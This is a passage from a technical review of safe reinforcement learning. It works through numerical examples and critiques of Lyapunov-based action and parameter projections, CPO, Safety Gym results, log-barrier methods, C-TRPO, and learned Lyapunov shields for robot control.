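Suppose a_B = (0, 0), g = (3, 4), ε = 1 and η = 0, and the network outputs (1, 1). The predicted rise in the L-value is 7, so λ = (7 − 1)/25 = 0.24. The layer subtracts 0.24 × (3, 4) and executes (0.28, 0.04), which has a predicted rise of exactly 1. With the plus sign, the agent would execute (1.72, 1.96), and the predicted rise would be 13.

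The prediction is exact only if Q_L is linear in the action. If Q_L has a curvature of 10 in every direction, the true rise is larger by ½ × 10 × ‖a − a_B‖² = 0.4, so it is 1.4 instead of 1. If the same happened in every state the agent visited, the expected harm would exceed the budget by 40 per cent of what the baseline had left unspent. A larger η reduces the error by keeping the action closer to the baseline:

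| η | Executed action | Predicted rise | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.28, 0.04) | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | (0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.8 |

For this proposal, η must be at least 0.88 to keep the true rise within 1, which leaves little of the proposed action. A less drastic remedy would be to evaluate the critic at the corrected action and move that action towards a_B until the critic's value meets the limit. In the example, the agent would keep 77 per cent of the corrected action and execute about (0.21, 0.03). The pseudo-code does not include this check.

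The slope at the baseline action can also be zero even when other actions are dangerous. The car that has to steer around an obstacle hits it at steering angles within 0.3 of zero. If the baseline steers at 0.5, small changes in the angle do not affect the harm, so g is zero, the linear constraint permits every angle, and the layer would let the car drive straight into the obstacle.

The closed form also leaves out the motors' limits. Suppose each component of the action must lie between −1 and 1, and g is (4, −1) instead of (3, 4). The layer then changes the proposal (1, 1) to (0.53, 1.12). Cutting the second component back to 1 raises the predicted harm to 1.12, above its limit of 1. A general solver for quadratic programmes, which Chow and colleagues mention as an alternative, could include the allowed range for each component.

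### Which state the layer checks, and against what

Unlike θ-projection, a-projection applies a constraint in every state the agent reaches. Suppose the agent at C can choose a degree of rashness r from 0 to 1, and reaches the hazard with probability r. The L-value has a slope of 1.4 in r, so the layer limits r to 2/7, no matter how the rest of the network has changed.

This works only if the critic is accurate at C. A critic trained on the baseline's runs has no data from C, so its slope there could be anything. If the slope were 0.4, the layer would permit r = 1 and the hazard would occur every time. θ-projection leaves unvisited states out of its constraint, whereas a-projection includes them but relies on an untested estimate.

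The layer also needs a feasible baseline action in each state. The pseudo-code takes this action from the previous network, πθₖ, without its safety layer. But the policy that met the previous constraints was the network combined with its layer, which depended on an earlier baseline. To use that corrected policy as the baseline, an agent would have to keep the whole chain of networks or train a new one to imitate the corrected policy, as SDQN does. If it uses the uncorrected network instead, the proof's assumption of a feasible baseline may fail. In the numerical example, the agent would then measure the next change from (1, 1), an action the layer had rejected.

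The Gaussian policies that Chow and colleagues use in their experiments add another gap. If the layer corrects only the mean action, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both dimensions increases the expected rise in the example by another 0.4, to 1.8. In the 2019 version, Chow and colleagues say that a Gaussian policy needs a correction to its standard deviation as well as its mean, but in the 2020 version they leave policies with a learned variance to future work.

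### How the layer affects learning

Many proposals lead to the same executed action. With the numbers above and η = 0, the proposals (1, 1) and (1.3, 1.4) both become (0.28, 0.04), because they differ only in the direction of g. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. When the constraint is active, the derivative of the executed action with respect to m is the matrix

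I − ggᵀ/(gᵀg),

which removes everything that points along g. A network trained through the layer therefore receives no signal to move its proposals back towards the permitted side, even if the best action lies well inside it.

The alternative is to treat the layer as part of the environment, so that the critic evaluates the proposed action rather than the executed one. A perfect critic would then be flat in the direction of g, which has the same effect on the gradient, but an imperfect critic may retain some useful slope. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage when gradients passed through the layer. When the layer is part of the environment, a common remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Training through the layer with suitable penalties of this kind matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of environments.

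They also prove that the choice makes no difference for algorithms with stochastic policies whose critic estimates only state values. Their safe sets are convex and their constraints hold at every step, so aliasing lowers performance but does not affect safety. The same should apply to a-projection, where the loss of gradient slows the search for a good policy but does not loosen the constraint.

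Chow and colleagues count training through the layer as an advantage over CPO, whose line search and conjugate-gradient steps prevent it. But their pseudo-code updates the network as if the layer were not there and corrects the actions afterwards.

### Safeguard steps and smaller budgets

For a policy that is over budget, Chow and colleagues' safeguard is the step

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α_sg · ∇D(θₖ),

where D(θ) is the expected total harm and α_sg is a separate learning rate. If α_sg is much larger than the usual rate, the policy recovers quickly but may become too cautious. With several budgets, the step applies to the one with the worst violation.

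CPO has a similar recovery step, which it uses only when no update within the KL limit can satisfy the constraint. The step moves the parameters by −√(2κ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b, where b is now the gradient of the expected total harm. To first order, this reduces the expected harm as much as the KL limit allows. In the two-parameter example with κ = 0.01, the reduction is about 0.16, so a policy that is over budget by 1 would need at least seven updates if b and H stayed the same.

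Detecting the violation can take many runs. Suppose the limit on expected harm is 0.4 and the policy's expected harm is 0.45. If each run ends in harm 0 or harm 1, an agent needs about 400 runs before the gap is twice the standard error.

An agent that resumes normal updates as soon as it is back within the budget can soon exceed it again. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it by a large margin. They attribute this to noisy estimates and to a constraint that affects the update only when the policy is already close to the limit. In their own method, a policy that exceeds the budget stays in recovery until its harm falls below a lower threshold, which was 80 per cent of the budget in their experiments.

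Training with a smaller budget reduces ε in advance. In the a-projection example, reducing ε from 1 to 0.70 lowers the true rise to 1. If the baseline is harmless, this means training with 70 per cent of the budget. Reducing ε cannot remove the whole error, because even with ε = 0 the layer lets the action move at right angles to g, and the curvature still adds 0.2.

A margin does not make CPO's bound useful either. Gao and colleagues derive a version of the bound for their own method that subtracts from the budget an extra cost meant to offset underestimated harm. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and a budget of 5, even a margin equal to the whole budget would cover the bound's extra term only if A_max were below 0.0036.

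Achiam and colleagues use a safety margin that varies by state. They train a model to estimate the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, between 5 and 20 in most of their tasks, and add this estimate to the harm. The agent then receives a penalty as it approaches danger, which also gives the critic more to learn from when harm is rare. Chow and colleagues decided against this approach because designing the added penalty requires knowledge of the environment.

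For state C, no reduction in the budget affects θ-projection. The slopes of the expected harm are zero at the baseline, so CPO's constraint permits the agent to go right and be rash every time.

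## What the continuous-control experiments show

Neither projection has a proof that covers neural networks, so only experiments can show how well they keep an agent within its budget. Chow and colleagues tested both on simulated robots and on a navigation task. They report that harm settled below the budget on the robots but stayed above it on the navigation task. Independent tests gave less favourable results for a re-implemented a-projection and for CPO, which uses the same constraint as θ-projection.

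### Four simulated tasks

Chow and colleagues used four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, three of them based on tasks that Achiam and colleagues designed for CPO.

| Task | The agent earns reward for | What counts as harm | Steps per run | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | running fast | each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | moving around a circle of radius 15 | each step more than 2.5 to either side of the centre | 65 | 7 |
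| Point-Gather | collecting apples | each bomb collected | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant-Gather | collecting apples with a four-legged robot | each bomb collected | up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

These budgets are fairly generous. HalfCheetah is allowed to break its speed limit in a quarter of its steps, and the agent in Point-Circle is allowed to leave the permitted strip in about one step out of nine.

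The Gather tasks, as the paper's appendix describes them, hardly test the constraint. Point-Gather has two apples worth 10 each, and each bomb subtracts 10 from the reward and also counts as harm. A policy that collects more than two bombs per run has a negative return, which is worse than standing still. Maximising the return would therefore keep the agent within either budget without any constraint. The same holds in Ant-Gather, which has eight apples worth 10 each and eight bombs that subtract 20 each. If the robot can collect each bomb only once, it cannot reach the DDPG budget of 10. Chow and colleagues nevertheless report that the unconstrained agents exceeded the budgets, so either those agents learned poorly or the rewards differed from the description.

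### How the authors chose the settings

Each learning curve averages ten training runs with different random seeds. For every algorithm, Chow and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, the weight of the KL penalty, and whether to use natural gradients and safeguard steps. They reported the setting with the best return "plus certain degree of constraint satisfaction". The curves therefore show how each method behaves after this tuning, not on a first attempt. On a physical robot, the discarded runs could cause harm.

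The search also makes it harder to tell why a method was safe. It could switch the safeguard steps on or off, so a curve may have stayed below the budget as much because of those steps as because of the projection.

Chow and colleagues used SPPO, their own θ-projection with PPO, in place of the original CPO, so their comparison with CPO is between their own two projections. In many cases, a-projection learned faster and violated the constraint less than θ-projection.

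### Where the projections kept to the budget

Chow and colleagues report that harm under the Lyapunov methods quickly settled below the budget, while the unconstrained agents exceeded it and the Lagrangian method hovered around it. Settling below the budget, even quickly, is a weaker result than the theorem for finite problems, which guarantees that every policy is within the budget from the start.

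Of the four tasks, the Lagrangian method did best in Point-Circle. With DDPG it earned a much higher return than the projections but exceeded the budget more often, and with PPO it matched them on both return and constraint violations. In the other three tasks, the DDPG version had a much lower return than at least one of the projections, and the PPO version, unlike the projections, violated the constraint during training. The method is sensitive to its initial multiplier, and these results already include a grid search to tune it.

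The DDPG algorithms learned faster than the PPO algorithms in every task except Point-Circle, but they were worse at limiting harm. The harm limits in the Gather tasks partly hide this difference because they are twice as high for DDPG. An average of three bombs per run in Point-Gather would be within the limit for DDPG but above it for PPO. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* states that the PPO versions could meet lower limits.

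Chow and colleagues attribute the difference to the older data in DDPG's replay buffer. This is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of the data, because PPO also penalises large changes to the policy, which could reduce violations even if both methods had equally good data.

### The navigation robot

In the most realistic test, a wheeled robot had to drive to a goal it could not see, without a map. The robot observed its position and velocity relative to the goal, along with 64 laser distance readings, and controlled its forward and turning speed. It trained in a simulator with noisy observations and actions, in runs of 100 steps (20 seconds). Chow and colleagues compared only DDPG-based methods in this test.

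The constraint cost is the robot's speed when it is touching or nearly touching an obstacle, and zero otherwise. This is meant to let the robot brush against a wall but not ram it. The paper describes the total as impact energy, but energy grows with the square of speed, while this cost is only proportional to speed. One step of contact at 2 metres per second adds as much to the total as four steps at 0.5, even though the single faster impact has four times the kinetic energy of the four slower ones combined.

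The budget is 100, but its physical meaning is unclear. The appendix divides each step's cost by the number of steps, so a robot with a top speed of about 2 metres per second could hardly accumulate more than a few units per run. The reported figures presumably use a different scale.

All the methods, including both projections, ended training above this budget. Chow and colleagues blame approximation error, randomness in the task and a budget that may have been too strict. A strict budget alone does not explain the failure, because in a finite, known problem safe policy iteration respects any budget for which it has a feasible starting policy. Either the navigation agents never had such a policy, or they had one and the approximations led to later policies that exceeded the budget.

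The Lyapunov projection methods still succeeded more often than unconstrained DDPG and the Lagrangian method. Chow and colleagues counted a run as successful if the robot reached the goal before using up its harm budget. A policy can succeed in many runs and still exceed the budget on average if its other runs go far enough over it.

The two projections kept their advantage in a different building. The robot had trained in a space of 22 by 18 metres with goals 5 to 10 metres away. The new building measured 60 by 47 metres, about seven times the area, and the goals were up to 15 metres away. Every method succeeded less often as the distance grew, but over 100 test tasks the two projections succeeded more often and caused less harm than the other methods.

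Finally, Chow and colleagues put the finished a-projection policy on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can reach 7 kilometres per hour. The robot drove 500 metres through an office, doing each of 12 tasks five times. They report that it reliably avoided obstacles, including people who walked into its path, and that it sometimes stopped when it found no clear way through. Unlike the simulated robot, it also wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped.

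This was a test of deployment, since the policy was no longer learning. Even if all 60 drives were independent and free of collisions, the test was too small to rule out a true collision rate as high as 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### From "safe" to "near-safe"

The 2020 version of the work describes its methods more cautiously than the 2019 version. The 2019 abstract requires the agent to interact with its environment "only through safe policies", and the conclusion states that the algorithms "achieve safe learning". In 2020, these phrases became "only through near-safe policies" and "enforce near-safe learning". The abstract also replaced "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction" with "enforcing" it. The tasks and budgets had not changed, and the 2019 version had already reported the navigation policies that ended above the budget.

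Chow and colleagues concede in the experiments section of their 2020 paper that the algorithms "have no provable safety guarantee", though in the introduction they still promise policies that are safe during training.

### CPO on harder tasks

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. The layout changes in every run, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. They trained agents on 18 tasks with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run, using three random seeds for each task.

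The table gives their averages relative to unconstrained PPO. "Excess harm" is how much the final policy exceeds the budget. TRPO is the policy gradient method that CPO extends.

| Method | Return | Excess harm at the end | Harm over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Lagrangian with PPO | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Lagrangian with TRPO | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

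CPO's final policies exceeded the budget by more than half the amount that policies trained without a constraint did. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the budget, but their returns were much lower. Ray and colleagues note that CPO's result contradicts the original CPO paper, and they attribute the failure to approximation errors on harder tasks. The finding is especially credible because Achiam, one of Ray's coauthors, also led the work on CPO. However, this version of CPO lacked the learned model of approaching danger that the original paper used to adjust the harm signal, and Ray and colleagues caution that they tuned all the methods by hand.

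The paper does not test the Lyapunov projections, but it notes that CPO is closely related to θ-projection, so there is little reason to expect θ-projection to do better than CPO on these tasks.

### An independent test of a-projection

Sikchi and colleagues tested a-projection on 12 Safety Gym tasks, again with a budget of 25 and three seeds. They used it as a baseline for their own method, which also builds on Lyapunov constraints, and reimplemented it because the original code was unavailable. For each method they recorded the share of policies during training that exceeded the budget.

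They also tested a rule with no constrained update. The agent takes a step that only increases the reward if the latest policy is safe, and one that only reduces harm if the policy is unsafe. This isolates the effect of recovery steps such as the safeguard of Chow and colleagues.

The table averages the results over the eight tasks with the two simpler robots, Point and Car.

| Method | Unsafe policies during training | Final return relative to PPO |
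|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | almost all | 1 |
| Recovery steps only | 68% | 0.45 |
| CPO | 55% | 0.21 |
| Lagrangian with PPO | 53% | 0.47 |
| a-projection | 49% | 0.30 |
| Sikchi and colleagues' method | 6% | 0.38 |

On average, about half of the policies a-projection produced were unsafe. The share ranged from 12 per cent on the Point robot's easier box-pushing task to 98 per cent on its harder goal task. That goal task may be impossible to do safely, since Sikchi and colleagues found no safe policy for it even when they trained an agent only to avoid harm.

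The other four tasks use a four-legged robot, Doggo. CPO and a-projection produced no unsafe policies on these tasks, but their returns were below 2 per cent of PPO's. The robot had barely learned to do them, so the low harm is not evidence that the constraint worked.

In Sikchi and colleagues' experiments, a-projection had fewer unsafe policies than the recovery rule on six of the eight Point and Car tasks. The projection therefore probably reduced violations, although it also reduced the average return by about a third. These results only partly support their conclusion that recovery steps are enough to explain how CPO and a-projection perform.

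They trace some of a-projection's violations to errors in distilling the corrected policy into a new network. Inaccurate critics also contribute. In a small test problem where reward and harm were identical, so the agent always had a reason to approach the limit, violations under CPO and a-projection rose quickly when the critics were trained on fewer samples.

How a task represents actions may also matter. Ray and colleagues warn that methods which replace an action with the nearest safe one can be sensitive to scaling. In the earlier example with two action components, a-projection turned the proposal (1, 1) into (0.28, 0.04), which raised the L-value by 1.4 against a limit of 1. If the designer measured the second component in units half as large, a-projection would instead produce an action equivalent to (−0.38, 0.54) in the original units, and the L-value would rise by 3.2.

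### Newer benchmarks

Recent work still uses CPO as a baseline, but two broad benchmarks omit the Lyapunov projections. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) implements eight methods on the same TRPO base, including CPO, a Lagrangian method and the one-step safety layer that a-projection adapts. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe methods on eight simulated tasks, with ten seeds and 500 million training steps per run. It includes neither CPO nor a Lyapunov method. None of the seven was best across all tasks, and learning safe policies from camera images remained largely unsolved. One of the seven, CRPO, alternates between steps that increase reward and steps that reduce harm, much like the recovery rule of Sikchi and colleagues.

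*SteinGate* (2026) reports results for CPO that agree with those from Safety Gym: returns were relatively high, but harm stayed close to or above the limit, with frequent violations during training. The paper's Lagrangian baselines also stayed above the limit, whereas those of Ray and colleagues nearly met it. Such differences suggest that tuning and the choice of tasks strongly affect how safe a method appears.

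### What a learning curve can establish

These studies also measure safety in different ways, and the main measures miss different things. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), which includes CPO among its baselines, counts the runs that violate the constraint, although a policy that meets a CMDP budget on average can have many such runs. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures how often violations occur, how quickly the agent recovers and how much reward it keeps while recovering.

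| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of the final policy | Tomilin and colleagues, main results | violations earlier in training |
| Average harm over training | Ray and colleagues | large violations offset by safer periods |
| Share of unsafe policies | Sikchi and colleagues | how far each policy exceeds the budget |
| Time until the agent is safe again | Belouadah and colleagues | how much harm it does in that time |

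Suppose the budget is 25. One agent has an expected harm of 25 throughout training, while another has an expected harm of 10 for 90 per cent of its policies and 160 for the rest. Both average 25, but a tenth of the second agent's policies have more than six times the harm the budget allows. The share of unsafe policies would show this difference, but it counts small violations the same as large ones. An agent that stays within 1 per cent of the budget, sometimes above and sometimes below, could have as many unsafe policies as one that regularly doubles it.

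Averaging over seeds also hides violations. The shaded bands in the plots by Chow and colleagues show one standard deviation across training runs. If the average harm in HalfCheetah-Safe is 45 with a standard deviation of 10, the curve is below the budget of 50, but assuming normally distributed results, about three in ten runs exceed the budget at that point.

Even the estimate of a single policy's expected harm is noisy. For the Point and Car robots, Ray and colleagues collected 30 runs per update, totaling 30,000 steps. If harm varied between runs with a standard deviation of 30, the average of 30 runs would have a standard error of about 5.5. A policy with a true expected harm of 20 would then appear to exceed the budget of 25 almost one time in five, and a policy with a true expected harm of 30 would appear safe just as often.

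Experiments can therefore show that a method exceeds its budget under particular conditions, as the navigation test did, or that one method usually causes less harm than another on similar tasks. But they cannot establish that every policy will be safe on a new task, where the critics may be wrong in states that no earlier test included.

Even an agent that always kept to its budget would do all the harm the budget allows, which for HalfCheetah could mean 2.5 million steps above the speed limit in 50,000 runs. Ray and colleagues consider it a basic limitation of standard model-free methods without a replay buffer that they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian methods, which limit expected cost, with a hard safety filter, and notes that physical systems often still need separate safeguards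 during training and deployment.

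## Other ways to keep each policy update safe in continuous control

Proofs of safety at every update exist for policy gradients, but each has a limitation. A method that uses logarithmic barriers keeps every policy within the budget with high probability, but it needs a very large number of runs. For methods that reshape the trust region, the exact proof covers only an idealised version. Shields that correct individual actions can guarantee safety at every moment instead of on average, but they need a good model of how the robot moves.

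| Approach | What it limits | Guarantee | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | expected total harm | every policy, with high probability | a feasible start, known bounds on curvature, many runs |
| Safe trust region | expected total harm | exact for an idealised version in finite problems | exact gradients |
| Learned Lyapunov shield | distance from a target motion, at every moment | exact if the certificate and model are right | known mechanics, with a learned correction |
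| Barrier-function filter | closeness to unsafe states, at every moment | exact if the model is right | a model and a barrier function |

### Staying inside the budget with a logarithmic barrier

Let C(θ) and D(θ) be the expected task cost and the expected harm of a policy with parameters θ. A log-barrier method minimises

C(θ) − η · ln(d₀ − D(θ)),

where η is a small positive weight. The logarithm applies to the unspent budget, so the second term grows without limit as the harm approaches d₀. The constraint is on the total, and the method needs no Lyapunov function and no condition at each state.

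The barrier alone does not ensure safety, because a long step can jump over it. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the steps near the edge. Let m be the unspent budget, g the slope of the harm in the direction of the step, and M an upper bound on its curvature. A step of length s raises the harm by at most |g|s + ½Ms². If

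s ≤ m / (2|g| + √(mM)),

the rise is at most m/2. Each update then leaves at least half of the unspent budget, so no sequence of updates can exceed the total.

The step rule works on the problem where θ-projection and CPO failed. In that problem, the baseline goes left and never reaches state C, where a rash action causes a harm of 1. Suppose one parameter θ sets both the probability of going right and the probability of being rash. The harm is θ², the cost is 4 − 2θ − θ² and the budget is 0.4. At θ = 0 the slope of the harm is zero, so a linear constraint permits θ = 1, where the harm is 1. The curvature is 2, so the step rule limits θ to 0.4/√0.8 = 0.447, where the harm is 0.2. The next step can be at most 0.083. The convergence proof requires a second limit on the step size, which can make the steps shorter still.

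The barrier leaves some of the budget unused. With η = 0.1, its minimum is at θ = 0.602, where the harm is 0.362 and the cost is 0.1 above the best feasible cost of 2.34. Reducing η to 0.01 cuts the difference to 0.01 but brings the policy closer to the constraint boundary, where estimates have to be more accurate. The gradient of the barrier term is η∇D/(d₀ − D), so when little budget is left, a small error in estimating it changes the gradient a great deal. The agent allows for this by using a pessimistic estimate of the unused budget and a high estimate of the slope.

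### What the proof for policy gradients requires

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply this algorithm to policy gradients and prove that it is safe throughout learning. The agent estimates costs, harms and gradients only from runs of its current policy. The safety proof has three main assumptions:

- The first and second derivatives of log π(a|x) with respect to the parameters have known bounds, which also give the bound M on curvature. Gaussian policies with clipped actions can satisfy this.
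- The agent starts from a known policy with some budget to spare.
- Whenever a policy is close to the edge, some change of parameters lowers the harm at no less than a fixed rate.

With one constraint and T updates, the probability that every policy is feasible is then at least 1 − Tδ. The agent chooses δ in advance. The number of runs per update grows only with ln(1/δ), so reducing δ from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million only doubles the number of runs.

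This result avoids several of the problems that made the Lyapunov proof fail. Parameters can affect every state at once, because the method checks only their combined effect on total harm. No critic has to be accurate in states that older policies visited. The agent explores through the policy's own randomness, so it executes exactly the policy whose harm it estimated. The guarantee still covers only the expected total harm.

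Convergence also requires the policy to stay random enough to explore and the policy class to be rich enough to come close to an optimal policy. The number of samples needed to bring the final policy within about ε of the optimum, plus an error due to the policy class, then grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many samples. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with a leading primal-dual method that needs only about 1/ε⁴ samples but guarantees zero violation only on average over the updates. If all other factors were equal, safety at every update would take 100 times as many samples at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 times as many at ε = 0.01.

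The discount factor matters even more. With one constraint, Ni and Kamgarpour's sample bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ)²², which is 10⁴⁴ when γ is 0.99. This is a worst-case bound, too large to help an engineer estimate how many runs a real robot would need. With fewer runs than the theorem requires, its guarantee no longer applies.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their log-barrier method on a grid with discrete actions. The agent stayed feasible using step sizes computed from its own data. Two rival methods also stayed feasible, but only after their step sizes were tuned by hand, and on a physical robot the settings that failed during tuning could do harm. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether their method needs so many samples because of its design or because any safe exploration would.

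### Log barriers with neural networks

Usmanova and colleagues tested the algorithm on goal-reaching tasks from Safety Gym, with camera images as input and a policy of about 588,400 parameters. The agent learned a model of its environment and estimated cost and harm from simulated runs in that model. This requires fewer real runs but, as they acknowledge, breaks the assumption that the estimates are unbiased.

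The paper also argues that the regularity assumption near the edge holds because there is only one constraint. Having one constraint rules out conflicts between constraints, but it does not ensure that the slope of the harm stays away from zero near the edge, which the assumption also requires.

Usmanova and colleagues first trained the agent on an easier version of the task, with a larger goal area, to obtain a feasible starting policy, and then switched to a smaller goal. Across three robots and five random seeds, the log-barrier agent stayed safe after the switch, while an agent with an augmented Lagrangian method exceeded the limit as it adjusted its multiplier to the new task. The log-barrier agent earned slightly less reward. The test supports using the method to refine an already safe policy, since the first stage of training had to find that policy.

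Some newer work lets policies exceed the budget during training to avoid leaving budget unused. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a step that improves the reward without changing the harm, to first order, with one that moves the policy towards the edge of the budget. With exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the gap to the edge shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T updates. But the policy may approach the edge from either side, so training can include many policies that are over budget. This is acceptable in a simulator, where only the final policy matters.

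### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

CPO limits how far each update may move the policy and adds the budget as a separate constraint. Milosevic and colleagues build the budget into the measure of distance itself. Their method is called C-TRPO. If m is the unspent budget under the old policy and m′ the unspent budget under the new one, the distance is the average KL divergence plus β times

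m · ln(m/m′) − m + m′.

This term is zero when m′ = m and grows without limit as m′ approaches zero. With m = 0.4, halving the unspent budget gives 0.077, and cutting it to a hundredth of its original value gives 1.45. Every policy within a finite distance of a safe policy is therefore safe, whatever the size δ of the trust region.

The agent cannot compute this distance, because m′ depends on the expected harm of a policy that has not yet run. Like CPO, C-TRPO instead predicts the change in harm from the states that the old policy visits. In the problem with left and right, the old policy never reaches C, so the predicted change and the extra term are zero for every update. C-TRPO therefore fails to detect updates that exceed the budget here, as CPO does, although the exact distance would have ruled them out.

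The approximation also weakens the barrier in a less obvious way. It reverses the roles of the old and new policies, and with the function that Milosevic and colleagues use in their experiments, the extra term becomes

m′ · ln(m′/m) + m − m′.

As m′ approaches zero, this tends to m, not infinity. The algorithm still rejects any update that it predicts will exceed the budget. But if β = 1 and the unspent budget is already smaller than δ, the extra term alone no longer keeps the policy away from the budget limit. Milosevic and colleagues considered a logarithmic term, which would still grow without limit, but chose this one because it performed better.

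Milosevic and colleagues prove safety during training for an idealised process in which the policy changes continuously in time, following exact gradients. The problem must be finite, and the parameters must be able to represent every policy, as a table of action probabilities can. If the process starts from a safe policy, it never leaves the safe set, and it converges to an optimal safe policy. This is an advantage over the log barrier, which converges to a slightly higher cost when η is fixed. They infer that the practical algorithm should also stay safe if its trust region is small enough and its estimates are accurate enough, but they do not say how small or how accurate. For a single practical update, they prove a bound of the same form as CPO's. The bound is tighter because the extra term uses up part of the trust region, so the policy can change less, but it still allows violations.

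In experiments, C-TRPO reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Milosevic and colleagues compared it with nine other methods on eight simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. They measured "cost regret", the sum of the amounts by which successive policies exceed the budget. Safe policies add nothing to this sum, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. C-TRPO matched the leading methods on return, and its final policies were within the budget on average, unlike CPO's. C-TRPO also had notably lower cost regret than the other high-return methods. P3O, a penalty method, had even lower cost regret, but it had a lower return because it stayed further from the budget limit.

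C-TRPO's results depend closely on how accurately it estimates harm. In tests that removed individual components, its recovery rule and reshaped trust region each appeared to reduce violations.

### Learned certificates for robot arms

Chow and colleagues' a-projection corrects every action, but it relies on a learned L-value, which it treats as linear in the action. For a robot arm, the linearity can be exact, because joint torques enter the equations of motion linearly. At any instant, the rate of change of a smooth function V of the state is therefore also linear in the torques.

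Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use this to build a shield for an arm that has to follow a given motion. A conventional controller supplies most of the torque, and a learned policy adds a correction. A neural network supplies the function

V(x) = xᵀP(x)x,

where the construction of the network ensures that the matrix P(x) is positive definite. V is therefore positive everywhere except at the origin. The shield requires V to fall at a rate of at least αV, for some α > 0. If a(x) + b(x)ᵀτ is the rate of change of V under torque τ, the shield replaces the proposed torque with the nearest τ that satisfies

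b(x)ᵀτ ≤ −a(x) − αV(x).

The solution has the same closed form as a-projection, but in continuous time the constraint here is exactly linear. A digital controller reintroduces a small error because it holds each torque for a short interval.

The theorems hold only under certain conditions. In states where b(x) is zero, torque doesn't affect how fast V falls, so the arm's existing motion must reduce V fast enough on its own. The proof that the shield always has a solution assumes this, and the paper proposes checking it on data. The proof also assumes that torque can take any value, but real motors have limits.

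The proof of stability also assumes that the shield enforces its condition exactly. A second theorem handles errors in the model of the arm with a margin equal to the slope of V times the size of the error. Cirrincione and Fagiolini give a slope of up to about 600 in the region they consider, so an error of 0.01 could require a margin of 6 in the rate at which V falls. They describe their constants as conservative.

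The learned function V has a statistical guarantee, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound that extends what the agent observed on sampled states to a bounded region. The proof is therefore exact about what the shield does when the certificate and the model are correct, but only probabilistic about whether the certificate is correct. The guarantee also differs from a CMDP budget, since an arm that follows its target motion closely can still hit a person standing in its path.

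On a simulated arm with two joints, the method reduced the tracking error by 41 per cent with normal friction and 24 per cent with stronger friction, and most of the gain came from the learned certificate. Larger arms were harder, and a companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026), reports that the shield was active about 70 per cent of the time on high-dimensional arms. A policy that the shield overrides so often has little control over the robot, and the work on action aliasing suggests that it may learn little from the actions it proposes.

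### When "provably safe" still allows violations

*TRIDENT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends Lyapunov constraints to teams of agents, such as drones that share a computing task. If all the agents change their policies at once, each agent's estimate of harm is out of date because it assumes the others' old policies. The agents therefore update in turn, and each accounts for the new policies of those before it.

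The paper's theorem bounds the total violation over K updates by a constant times √K. The average violation per update then shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing, and after 10,000 updates it could be 100 times the constant. This is weaker than the "provably safe" learning in the full title and the claim in the abstract that the update enforces feasibility at every iteration. The algorithm also includes a recovery step for policies that are over budget, which it would not need if every policy were feasible.

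The Lyapunov condition in the paper also differs from that of Chow and colleagues in an important respect. With L as the expected harm under the old policy, it requires

E[L(x′)] − L(x) ≤ −α · (L(x) − d₀).

This condition omits the harm of the current step. Suppose each step in some state causes a harm of 1, the old policy leaves that state immediately for a harmless one, and the budget is 1. L is then 1 in that state. A new policy that stays there forever keeps L at 1 and so satisfies the condition, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted harm is 100. Chow and colleagues' condition would rule out this policy, as would the constraint that TRIDENT's agents use in practice, which is CPO's linear constraint applied to one agent at a time. In effect, TRIDENT inherits CPO's approximations and its reliance on learned estimates of harm.

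In experiments, TRIDENT had 95.5 per cent fewer violations during training than an unconstrained method and 76.3 per cent fewer than a multi-agent version of CPO. It still had nearly a quarter as many violations as multi-agent CPO.

Jeddi and colleagues extend safe DQN by estimating how uncertain the learned harm values are. They train several networks on different samples of the data and switch off random parts of each network when it makes a prediction. The agent uses the spread of their predictions to estimate the probability that an action will break the constraint, and favours actions for which this probability is low. In their grid tasks, this improved both safety and task performance.

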